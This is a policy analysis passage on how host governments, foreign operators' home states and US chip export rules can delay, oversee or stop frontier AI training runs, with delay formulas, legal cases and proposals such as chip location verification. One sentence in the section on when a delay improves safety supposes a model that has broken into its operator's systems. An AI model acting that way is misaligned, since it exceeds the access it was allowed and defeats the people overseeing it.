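Reinforcement learning can split a run differently, with one site generating the model's attempts at tasks and another updating the model. *TensorHub* (2026) describes such a system across two data centers. Each generating chip would ordinarily wait 7.8 seconds for new weights. With the researchers' improvements, only the first two chips had to wait for the transfer between data centers, and they waited 2.5 seconds. The government hosting the generating site could interrupt the supply of attempts, but any site able to run the model could take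 over that work. If the government hosting the updating site ordered a shutdown, it could stop the learning until the developer moved the updating elsewhere.

This division of authority is mostly hypothetical so far. Microsoft's linked sites and Google's four test regions are all in the United States, where several states could act separately but the federal government has authority over all of these locations.

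### How long the delay would be

How far an order sets back a run depends on how much of the available computing the host controls. Let s be the host's share of all the computing the developer can use for the run, and T the time the run still needs. After the order, the developer has a fraction 1 − s of its computing left, so the rest of the run takes

T / (1 − s).

If a shutdown order removes 20% of a training run's computing capacity with 60 days left, the run will need 75 more days, assuming the developer has no spare capacity and can make good use of what remains. More generally, if the order removes a fraction s of the original capacity and the developer adds back a fraction r, a run with T days left will need T / (1 − s + r) days. In this example, adding back 10% cuts the time to about 67 days, and adding back 20% leaves only the delay from restarting the run.

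Adding computing power in the middle of a training run is already possible on a small scale. Decoupled DiLoCo describes training a 2-billion-parameter model on four groups of chips and adding twelve more from time to time. This cut the training time by 38% without making the model worse.

An order that a court or minister later lifts delays a run less than one that stays in force. If the run is still going when the order ends, the delay equals the order's duration multiplied by the share of the run's computing it covered. For example, a 50-day order, as long as the Dutch one against Nexperia, would delay a run by ten days if it covered a fifth of the computing.

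In the Norwegian example, the site held the whole run, so the order ends the run only if suitable capacity elsewhere does not exist, is already reserved by customers who will not give it up, or is covered by other governments' orders. Otherwise, the developer finishes the run later in another country.

### When a delay improves safety

In some emergencies, stopping immediately matters much more than whether the run later finishes two weeks late. If hackers are copying the weights from the site, or the model has broken into the operator's systems, switching off the machines can limit the damage.

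If the danger comes from what the finished model could do, a delay helps only if someone uses the time. Fifteen days might be enough for evaluators to test a checkpoint, the developer to fix a security flaw, or other governments to decide whether to act, but it is far too short to pass a law.

Competition limits the benefit further. If another developer is ten days behind with an equally capable model, delaying the leader by fifteen days postpones that capability by at most ten. The other developer then reaches it first, which makes things worse if that developer is less careful. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that, for some risks, a state that holds back alone may put itself at a disadvantage while doing little to reduce the danger. The delayed developer's researchers can also continue experiments elsewhere, so its next model may not be delayed at all.

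After a shutdown order, developers will also be wary of training in that country again, and if they all train elsewhere, its government will have no runs to inspect. The threat of an order may therefore be more useful than the order itself. At the rents in the Carnegie model, the operator of a 200 MW site would lose nearly $800 million if the site stood idle for two months, so it has good reason to press its tenant to accept a safety test. The threat is weaker if the tenant must pay rent whatever happens, or can easily move.

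### What coordination among hosts would add

When several host countries act together, their shares add up, and each additional country has a larger effect than the one before. The table applies the formula to a run that has sixty days left, is split equally among five host countries, and has no spare capacity.

| Hosts that order a stop | Share stopped | Days to finish | Days added by the latest host |
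|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 75 | 15 |
| 2 | 40% | 100 | 25 |
| 3 | 60% | 150 | 50 |
| 4 | 80% | 300 | 150 |
| 5 | 100% | Never | – |

A shutdown order ends a training run only if every country hosting chips the developer could use joins it. Once the others have joined, the last country left has the strongest reason to stay out, because the developer will pay well for the only chips still available.

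Computing is actually distributed much less equally. If a sixty-day run could use all the world's AI chips, shutdown orders from every country except the United States would cover about 28% of them and lengthen the run to 83 days. An American order alone would cover 72% and lengthen the run to 214 days.

Coordination between governments is much harder because a training run needs only a small part of the world's computing capacity. The 140,000 chips in the Norwegian example were about 0.7% of the world's total at the end of 2025. If a coalition covered 95% of the world's capacity, the capacity outside it would be about seven times what the run needs. Most of that would be in use or scattered over small sites, but a developer with enough money might be able to assemble what it needed. Coordination therefore works best against the very largest runs, which only a few sites can accommodate.

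A checkpoint can cross a border in under an hour, so if a second host country waits a week to issue its order, training may already have resumed at a third site. Governments would therefore have to agree beforehand on what justifies an order and who declares it. They would also need to check each other's compliance. Baker and colleagues expect states to be unwilling to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same.

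A smaller group could still hinder a run that one member has stopped if the others refused to host it. The developer would have fewer places to move the run, and those left might have slower links, older chips or less reliable power. Even if the run continued, the group would have more time to test the checkpoint or persuade the remaining hosts to refuse it.

### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put data centers in space, where there would be no host state. On November 25, 2026, the United States authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites for this purpose (Digital Journal, *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites*, 2026). The first is to be deployed by 2033 (Aviation Week, *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*). Google has booked a Blue Origin rocket to launch satellites for its own project, Suncatcher (Jewett,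 *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*, 2026). In December, Nvidia presented a version of its Vera Rubin computing platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX (Jewett, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*, 2026). These are preparations, and a frontier training run in orbit is still a long way off.

A training run in orbit would still be subject to national law, because under Article VIII of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it. American officials could not enter a data center on US-registered satellites or have a utility cut off its power, so they would have to order the operator to switch it off.

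## Foreign operators and the governments they answer to

A government can also exercise authority over a data center in another country through the company that runs it. If the operator of the 200 MW site in Norway is American, for instance, the US government can order the parent company to hand over records or cut off a customer. This works only if a law authorizes the order and the parent has enough control over the site to carry it out.

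### What a parent company can see and switch off

Big cloud companies manage their sites through central software, which engineers at headquarters can use to look up which customer has which chips, install updates, block accounts and shut machines down. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that these companies already have, at a minimum, billing records showing how many machines a customer had and for how long. They also measure how much data goes in and out, but they cannot check details such as the training data without access to the customer's code and files.

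Billing records alone are enough to put an upper limit on a training run. A customer that rents 50,000 H100s for 60 days, or 5.2 million seconds, can perform about

50,000 × 0.99 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 5.2 × 10^6 ≈ 10^26 FLOP

at 40% utilization. An accountant in Seattle could work this out for a site in Norway.

A foreign operator can cut off a customer just as easily. In July 2025, after the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended services to the company. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft soon restored the services.

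Some operators have much less control. A colocation company rents out space and power for other companies' machines and normally can't log in to them, so its home state would learn little about a training run by giving it orders. The home state of the company that administers the chips would learn more.

### What the CLOUD Act compels

The CLOUD Act of 2018 grew out of a dispute over a Microsoft customer's emails stored in Ireland. American prosecutors had a warrant for the emails, but an appeals court ruled in 2016 that the warrant did not cover data abroad. On the government's behalf, Wall, Blanco and colleagues asked the Supreme Court in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* to decide whether a provider must disclose messages it controls even if it stores them abroad. Congress settled the question by passing the Act before the court ruled. Under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and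 disclosure of communications and records*, a provider must now disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the data is stored.

The CLOUD Act did not change which companies come under American jurisdiction or give the police new authority to acquire data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Publication White Paper CLOUD Act*. Investigators still need the legal process the U.S. Code already required. They can get basic account details with a subpoena. Most other records require a court order based on specific facts that link the records to a criminal investigation, and the contents of files generally require a warrant.

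An American agency could therefore obtain usage logs from Norway if it suspected the developer of evading sanctions, but not merely because the training run was very large. The act does not let officials demand safety tests or regular reports, or stop a run. It also leaves some doubt about what a parent company controls. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (2020) attributes much of the confusion about the act to the lack of a clear definition. If a Norwegian subsidiary kept the logs and its American parent had no access to them, a court would have to decide whether the parent still controlled them.

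Other American laws go further. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. After declaring a national emergency, the president can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to forbid American companies to do business with a foreign person or company. Such an order against the French developer would force the American operator to stop serving it in Norway and everywhere else. This law would be much harder to use against an American developer.

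Like the United States, other jurisdictions can demand data from abroad. Osler's *Data sovereignty in light of the CLOUD Act* describes similar powers in Canada, Britain and the EU.

### What Chinese law compels

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese companies and citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. The duty isn't limited to particular records or suspected crimes, and a company has no clear way to challenge a request before an independent court. An agency could ask a Chinese operator for logs from a data center abroad, a customer's model weights, or access to the servers. Such requests are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how often agencies make them.

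China's Data Security Law of 2021 also forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval. If a Chinese company ran a data center in Kenya and kept the logs at its headquarters in China, it might need Beijing's permission to give them to Kenyan police.

Fear of Chinese law can lead a host government to act against a company before any harm has occurred. In November 2024, Canada ordered TikTok to close its Canadian business amid concern that China could compel its parent, ByteDance, to hand over users' data. TikTok challenged the order, and the Federal Court set it aside in a brief ruling in January 2026, Mondaq reported.

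### How much computing foreign companies operate

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much computing home states could reach in this way. They compiled 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of computing capacity. The investment they found totals $360 billion.

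| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects, but theirs are much larger than average. In 26 countries, they accounted for all the investment that the researchers could link to an American or Chinese operator. Chinese companies accounted for all of it in eight others, mainly in Africa and South Asia. Chinese-run sites outside China received only 1% of the total investment.

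The biggest weakness is the number of projects whose operator is unknown. Depending on who runs them, the American share of investment could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The share is 75% among projects with a known operator, but it is probably lower among the rest. The researchers started from a list of well-known cloud companies and treated them as operators unless a manual check showed otherwise, so they were more likely to recognize Microsoft than an obscure local firm.

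The search method may also have skewed the sample. The researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. They checked the results by hand and searched further if the answer was unclear. A search worded this way is more likely to find government projects and publicized partnerships than ordinary commercial sites. Public information on Chinese projects is scarce, and some of the planned sites may never open. The data also predate some of the largest AI projects outside the United States, including Stargate UAE.

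The dataset's definition of an operator also causes a problem for oversight because it includes both cloud providers and companies that only run the building. An American operator may therefore not have access to the chips.

Richardson and colleagues combined their result with an estimate that 54% of the world's data center capacity is in the United States. If American companies also run 48% of the rest, the US government could claim jurisdiction over 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48, or about 76%. Epoch AI's figures for AI chips, which put 72% in the United States and 18% outside both the United States and China, give a higher total. If American companies run 56% of that 18% and nothing in China, the total is 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.56, or about 82%. The nationality of operators adds only ten percentage points to this total, but it matters much more to a host like Norway because those ten points are more than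 half of the capacity outside the United States and China.

### Three levels of compute sovereignty

Governments often describe control over AI computing as "compute sovereignty". In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu divide this into three levels: how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centers, and which countries' companies supply the chips. An Amazon data center in Norway that uses Nvidia chips is Norwegian at the first level and American at the other two.

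The researchers examined nine public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market. The nine had 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, connected data centers. Of these, 132 regions in only 33 countries had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Twenty-four of those countries had infrastructure for training. Most countries therefore lacked compute sovereignty even at the first level.

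Ownership was more concentrated. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to figures from the same research that The New York Times published in June 2025. The third level is the most concentrated. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they had information about.

These counts give a small region the same weight as a huge one, and they leave out sites that companies build for their own use, such as Meta's. A country with training infrastructure may still have no site big enough for a frontier run.

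Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the level a government should care about depends on its aims. For instance, attracting data centers makes the supply of computing more secure but uses local energy, water and land. For oversight, the first two levels matter during a training run, while the chip maker's home state has most of its power before delivery, when it can refuse an export licence.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

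Heim and colleagues propose that governments use cloud companies to oversee AI developers, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The companies would protect models from theft and have three further roles:

- **Record keeper.** The company would keep data on who its largest customers are and how much computing they use.
- **Verifier.** It would check customers' identities and whether a customer's account of a training run matches its use of the chips.
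- **Enforcer.** It would limit or cut off a customer that broke the rules, for example by training without a required licence.

Most of the necessary data already exists, and few customers rent enough chips for a frontier run, so the burden would fall on a small number of companies. But a developer could split a run among several providers so that none saw the whole run, and the providers would have to share information to detect this. A company that trains its own models, such as Google, would be reporting on itself, and Heim and colleagues want extra outside scrutiny of such companies.

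They also expect foreign customers and governments to object if American companies report on them to Washington. One solution they suggest for allied countries is that the company report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the United States.

The United States began to adopt the record-keeping part. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreign customers that trained models with more than 10^26 FLOP. The department proposed rules in January 2024 that would also have required the companies to verify foreign customers' identities. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rules.

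California came closer to giving cloud companies an enforcement role. The bill SB 1047 would have required them to identify customers that rented enough computing to train a very large model, and to be able to promptly shut down the machines those customers rented. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The law California passed a year later puts its safety duties on developers.

### When the host orders disclosure and the home state forbids it

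Norwegian police investigating a crime might order the site's American operator to hand over the French developer's usage logs and model weights. The US Stored Communications Act, reproduced in Combs Waterkotte's *Chapter 121*, restricts what cloud providers can disclose about their customers. Its ban on giving customer records to a "governmental entity" covers only American authorities, so the operator could give Norway the logs. But the act also forbids providers to disclose the contents of customers' communications to almost anyone, and a foreign order is not normally an exception. If a court treated the weights as contents, the operator could not give them to Norway without breaking American law, unless the developer consented.

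The United States can lift this ban through an executive agreement with another country under the CLOUD Act. Britain and Australia have such agreements. The agreements apply only to certain criminal investigations and do not themselves oblige an American company to obey a foreign order, according to NYU's *DOJ Releases White Paper Addressing Scope & Implications of CLOUD Act*. Without an agreement, Norway would normally have to ask the American government for legal assistance.

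If Norway insisted on its order, the outcome would depend first on whether anyone at the site held the keys to the files. If only engineers in Seattle held them, Norway could punish the company but could not get the weights.

The operator would then compare the likely penalties. If refusing Norway's order meant a certain fine of $50 million, and obeying it meant a 10% chance of a $200 million penalty in the United States, the operator would obey, because the expected cost would be only $20 million. But the risk of executives going to prison at home, or of customers leaving, could easily change its decision.

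Canada and France have had a dispute of this kind since April 2024, when an Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud and its Canadian subsidiary to give police account records linked to four IP addresses. OVHcloud has data centers in Canada, but these addresses belonged to servers in France, Britain and Australia. France's 1968 blocking statute forbids companies from giving sensitive economic information to foreign authorities except through official channels. Offenders face up to six months in prison and fines of up to €90,000 per violation, according to heise online's *Canadian Court*. The French economy ministry warned that direct disclosure would be illegal, while the justice ministry promised to handle a formal request quickly.

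The court upheld its order in September 2025. According to *What digital sovereignty?* (2025), a critical account by a Canadian lawyer, the judge reasoned that OVH had a "virtual presence" in Canada, that France rarely enforced its blocking statute, and that the police were free to choose between a court order and the treaty. The lawyer objects that the judge treated separate companies as one and took the subsidiary's help in an earlier case as proof that it controlled its parent's data. The ruling gives subsidiaries a reason to stop helping the police voluntarily. Lachaud told the French parliament in *Décision d'un tribunal canadien concernant OVHcloud* that the company's position was untenable.

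OVH asked a higher court to review the decision. On July 31, 2026, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed that Canada had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and obstructing justice. OVHcloud plans to fight the charges.

The French fines are small for a company of OVH's size, but OVH has other reasons to refuse. Its headquarters and many of its staff are in France, and it promises customers that the law of the place where they store their data will protect it. More than two years after the order, long after a frontier training run would have ended, OVH still had not produced the records and Canada was prosecuting it. A host government that wants to avoid such a dispute could let operators build only if they agree to keep their logs at the site and employ local staff who can read them.

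### Sovereign clouds

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to keep foreign governments from obtaining customers' data or interrupting the service. Supporters point to cases where foreign ownership exposes customers to these risks. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French data from the company without French consent.

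The EU applies the same reasoning to friendly countries. Canadian companies that want sensitive European government contracts would have to keep the data centers, data and staff in the EU and employ EU citizens, and the Canadian government would have restricted access to the data (Geist, 2026). Geist's *What If the U.S. Demanded This?* describes these conditions as if the United States had imposed them on Canada.

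Sovereign clouds differ in how much they keep out of American hands:

| Arrangement | Could the US order the operator to disclose data? | What American companies still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary American cloud | Yes | The service, software and chips |
| American company's sovereign subsidiary | Probably, if the parent keeps control | The service, software and chips |
| Local company using American cloud software | Usually not | Software updates and chips |
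| Local company using its own cloud software | Usually not | Chips and the software needed to run them |

Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud is an example of the second arrangement. Bleu, a French company owned by Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud software under the third. Even a local company may have to answer to American courts if it does enough business in the United States.

Critics reply that local ownership does not end dependence on foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI can increase domestic control but often only change the form of that dependence. Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls this business "sovereignty as a service" and notes that Nvidia promotes the idea that every country needs sovereign AI while selling the chips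 for it. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, distinguishes legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to monitor and run the systems, which a government can lack even when it has legal sovereignty.

Dependence on foreign chips and software gives a foreign government little control over a training run in progress. If a Norwegian company ran the site, the United States could stop shipments of chips and software updates, but the installed chips would normally keep working and the run would probably finish. An American operator could halt a nine-week run within minutes of receiving an order. The critics are right that the dependence matters in the long term, since any operator will eventually need new chips.

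## Chip export rules as conditions on sites abroad

American law can apply to a site that has no American operator or developer. If a Norwegian company ran the 200 MW site for the French developer, US export rules would still cover the site's H100s wherever they went, because the chips are Nvidia designs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers most export controls on chips, can require a licence before anyone ships the H100s to the site or resells them within Norway.

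### How American law reaches a foreign-made chip

The foreign direct product rule applies American law to AI chips that never enter the United States, such as one shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Norway. The rule covers a foreign-made item that is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that comes from a factory whose key equipment is such a product. Leading chip designers use American software and leading factories use American machines, so nearly every advanced AI chip falls under the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote a version for AI chips in October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) widened that version and made its coverage depend partly on where the buyer is headquartered.

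Many of the chips under the rule can still move without a licence, depending on the destination, the buyer and the planned use. A Norwegian buyer generally needs none, while a company headquartered in China needs one almost everywhere. The buyer's ownership can determine whether a licence is needed. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) gives an example under a rule due to return in November 2026: a foreign chip made with American equipment needs a licence because the buyer is an affiliate of a blacklisted company.

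The foreign direct product rule does not fit neatly under territory, nationality or effects as grounds for jurisdiction, since the chip, its manufacturer and its buyer may all be foreign. When President Reagan applied American controls to foreign-made equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, European governments called this a breach of international law, and he lifted the controls after five months. Companies usually comply anyway because they need American machines, software and customers. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 after BIS extended the rule to chips made for Huawei.

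### What a licence can demand

The exporter applies for the licence, but the conditions can extend to the buyer and the site. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) is a detailed example. Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, where it previously presumed that it would refuse. The main conditions are:

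- **Supply.** The sales must not delay orders from American customers, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships for use in the United States.
- **Users.** The buyer must screen its customers and block unauthorized remote access. The applicant must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
- **Chips.** An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
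- **Site.** The application must describe the buyer's physical security.

None of this concerns which models the buyer trains or how anyone tests them.

BIS can send officers to a site before it grants a licence or after the chips arrive. These end-use checks establish whether the buyer is genuine and the chips are where they should be. The officers need the host government's consent, so a host can undermine American licensing on its territory by refusing, though it may then receive fewer chips. BIS had only about a dozen of these officers stationed abroad in 2024, and they handled every kind of controlled goods.

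In October 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security also began approving trusted data centers in advance, under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). An approved site could receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if it agreed to meet security requirements, report regularly and allow on-site reviews.

### From the Diffusion Rule to its repeal

In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to build these tools into a worldwide system. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended chip licensing to all countries and sorted them into three tiers. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026), countries in the first tier were exempt, those in the second could expect approval, and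 those in the third, including China, could expect refusal. Norway was in the first tier.

Most countries were in the second tier, where the default limit was about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027. That is little more than a third of the chips at the 200 MW site, so a frontier-scale site there would have needed a company with special authorization. Such companies had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, according to the regulations as reproduced by CustomsMobile. Authorized companies from first-tier countries could place no more than 25% of their AI computing outside that tier. The rule would have influenced where companies trained models far more directly than any later American rule has.

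It also created the first American export control on model weights, which covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including some trained abroad on American-designed chips. It was the only such measure that would have still applied after a model left the data center. According to Kaplan, however, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would have fallen below the threshold.

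The rule never took effect in practice. Most of its requirements were to apply from May 15, 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them. The rule formally remained in place while companies waited for a replacement. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* (2025) describes an industry unsure how to manage the risk, in which operators who only housed their tenants' servers may have assumed that export controls hardly concerned them.

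BIS clarified in May 2026 that the announcement had not also suspended the older licence requirement for Chinese companies buying chips outside China, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). Data centers already using such chips in good faith could keep doing so until further notice. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that BIS also highlighted its procedure for companies to report their own violations, a possible sign of stricter enforcement.

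BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, on November 19, 2026. No American rule now requires a licence specifically for exporting a frontier model's weights, although sanctions and controls on weapons-related uses can still apply. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

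### The rule of November 19, 2026

The measure that repealed the Diffusion Rule also closed a gap in the controls on China. BIS had held in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate such access directly, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. Before that bill became law, BIS required a licence for chips going into data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

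The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence if they know their chips will go to a data center that provides a significant volume of computing to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The bureau will decide applications case by case. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt.

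The requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data center imports chips for European customers and later signs a large Chinese customer, its owner or operator must then get a licence. Data centers that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, to continue the service, or "face future export restrictions". Some owners and operators may dispute that they did anything wrong, and Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's statements about the legality of past arrangements contestable.

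The second main change requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements. For example, Microsoft could import chips into Malaysia without a licence, while a local competitor would need one. The rule therefore favors operators that the United States can already regulate because of their nationality. A separate rule has covered the United Arab Emirates since July 2026.

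BIS also says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for the whole country. This gives a host government a reason to use its own inspection powers to identify Chinese customers on Washington's behalf.

### How low the threshold is

The licence requirement for remote access starts at 12,000,000 TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's maximum speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 at 16-bit precision, that gives

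989 × 16 ≈ 15,800.

At 8 bits the chip is twice as fast, so the score is the same. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Those chips need about 1 MW, or roughly one two-hundredth of the Norwegian site's power. At 40% utilization, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the threshold.

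No company could train a frontier model on so few chips in a useful time, so the rule covers much smaller customers too. It would affect a Chinese company that rents chips mainly to run models or adapt existing ones. The low threshold also makes it harder to split a large job into small contracts. BIS counts data centers together if they are networked to share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Three such sites that each rent 300 H100s to Chinese customers would exceed the limit, although each is well below it.

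A developer could still rent from unrelated providers. Ten providers with 700 H100s each would supply 7,000 chips, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 14 months if the chips worked together efficiently. Methods such as DiLoCo make this more plausible, but the providers would have to be unaware of the scheme, and BIS might regard the sites as linked. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the aggregation method as issues for companies to raise before the comment period ends on January 19, 2027.

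### Leverage before and after delivery

A licence gives the United States the most power before the supplier ships the chips. According to the Carnegie figures, each month of delay costs the owner of a 200 MW site about $90 million, so the owner has good reason to accept conditions.

American officials have fewer options once the chips are delivered. Export law mainly covers shipping and transferring goods, so the owner of lawfully acquired chips generally needs no further permission to use them, unless a licence condition applies or the data center takes on customers covered by the November rule. Refusing to supply spare parts works slowly. In Meta's Llama 3 run, even if each of the 419 faults had permanently destroyed a chip, the cluster would have lost only 2.6% of its chips in 54 days. At that rate, the Norwegian site would lose about 3% of its chips during a nine-week run, delaying it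 by roughly a day.

Withholding the next generation of chips is a much stronger measure over several years. If the site with the most computing capacity stopped receiving chips, two years later it would have about a tenth of the capacity of the new largest site, assuming growth continued at the recent rate.

| American measure | Effect on a nine-week run already under way | Effect over two years |
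|---|---|---|
| Refuse spare chips | About a day's delay | Growing loss of capacity |
| Withhold software updates | Usually little | More security flaws, trouble running new software |
| Refuse newer chips | None | Site falls far behind the frontier |
| Punish a violation | Could stop the run if the company depends on American business | Could exclude the company from American technology |

The civil fine for an export violation can reach twice the value of the transaction, so an illegal sale of $5 billion worth of chips could lead to a $10 billion fine. Serious offenders can go to prison for up to 20 years. BIS can also forbid others to supply a company or, in some cases, to use or service illegally exported chips, which is why the May 2026 reprieve for data centers mattered. But a developer that trains a dangerous model on lawfully supplied chips may not have broken any export rule.

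Punishing a violation also depends on finding it. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that lawmakers from both parties want tighter controls on China, federal investigators are examining whether companies unlawfully rerouted chips, and the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian companies.

### Location verification and the defense bill

One proposal for catching smugglers is to verify each chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so the round-trip time limits how far the chip can be from the server. If a chip answers a server in Oslo within 4 milliseconds, it is no more than 600 km away and can't be in China. A smuggler can add a delay to make the chip seem farther away but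 cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the key and puts it on a machine closer to the server.

Location verification has become a leading proposal for strengthening enforcement, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. But verification would do little about remote use, because a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents is still where the exporter said it would be.

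The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips, such as data center inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia belongs to the association, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says the company privately told him it could implement the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

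Under the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would choose the tracking method and have up to a year to impose it. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's "periodic" audits should be random, since an operator that expects inspectors can move incriminating equipment. The tracking requirement would apply only to chips that companies export or transfer after it takes effect, so most chips already abroad would remain untracked.

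Congress may pass the bill as part of the annual defense authorization act. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that act, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed a group of chip measures for it, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach this bill and two others, and that they were expected to publish the text within days. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months.

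### Whether the rules serve safety oversight

American chip rules mainly govern who can use the chips and where. The stated aim of the November rule is to stop certain foreign companies from using American chips to train or run models that could help them develop weapons, attack computer networks or spread disinformation. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar added that the rule would protect America's lead in AI.

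This can reduce some risks, because if fewer developers can train the most capable models, governments have fewer to watch and a dangerous capability may take longer to spread. But the rules apply equally to careful and careless developers from the same country. If no sanctions or other restrictions apply, the French developer in Norway can train a model of any size without telling BIS what the model can do, while a Chinese developer may need a licence for a model that poses little danger.

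The Diffusion Rule was the closest the United States came to linking chip access with safety. It favored companies and countries willing to accept safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Its detailed requirements for data centers mostly concerned security, such as preventing the theft of chips and weights. Those requirements would have helped keep a dangerous model from criminals, but they would not have required anyone to find out whether a model was dangerous.

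### Adding safety conditions to licences

BIS could add a modest condition giving the data center's operator the duties that Heim and colleagues propose for cloud companies, such as reporting on large customers and protecting those customers' model weights. A stronger condition would make the operator refuse large jobs from developers that had not given evaluators access to their models. BIS already requires customer lists, security plans and independent tests of chips, so some of the necessary procedure exists.

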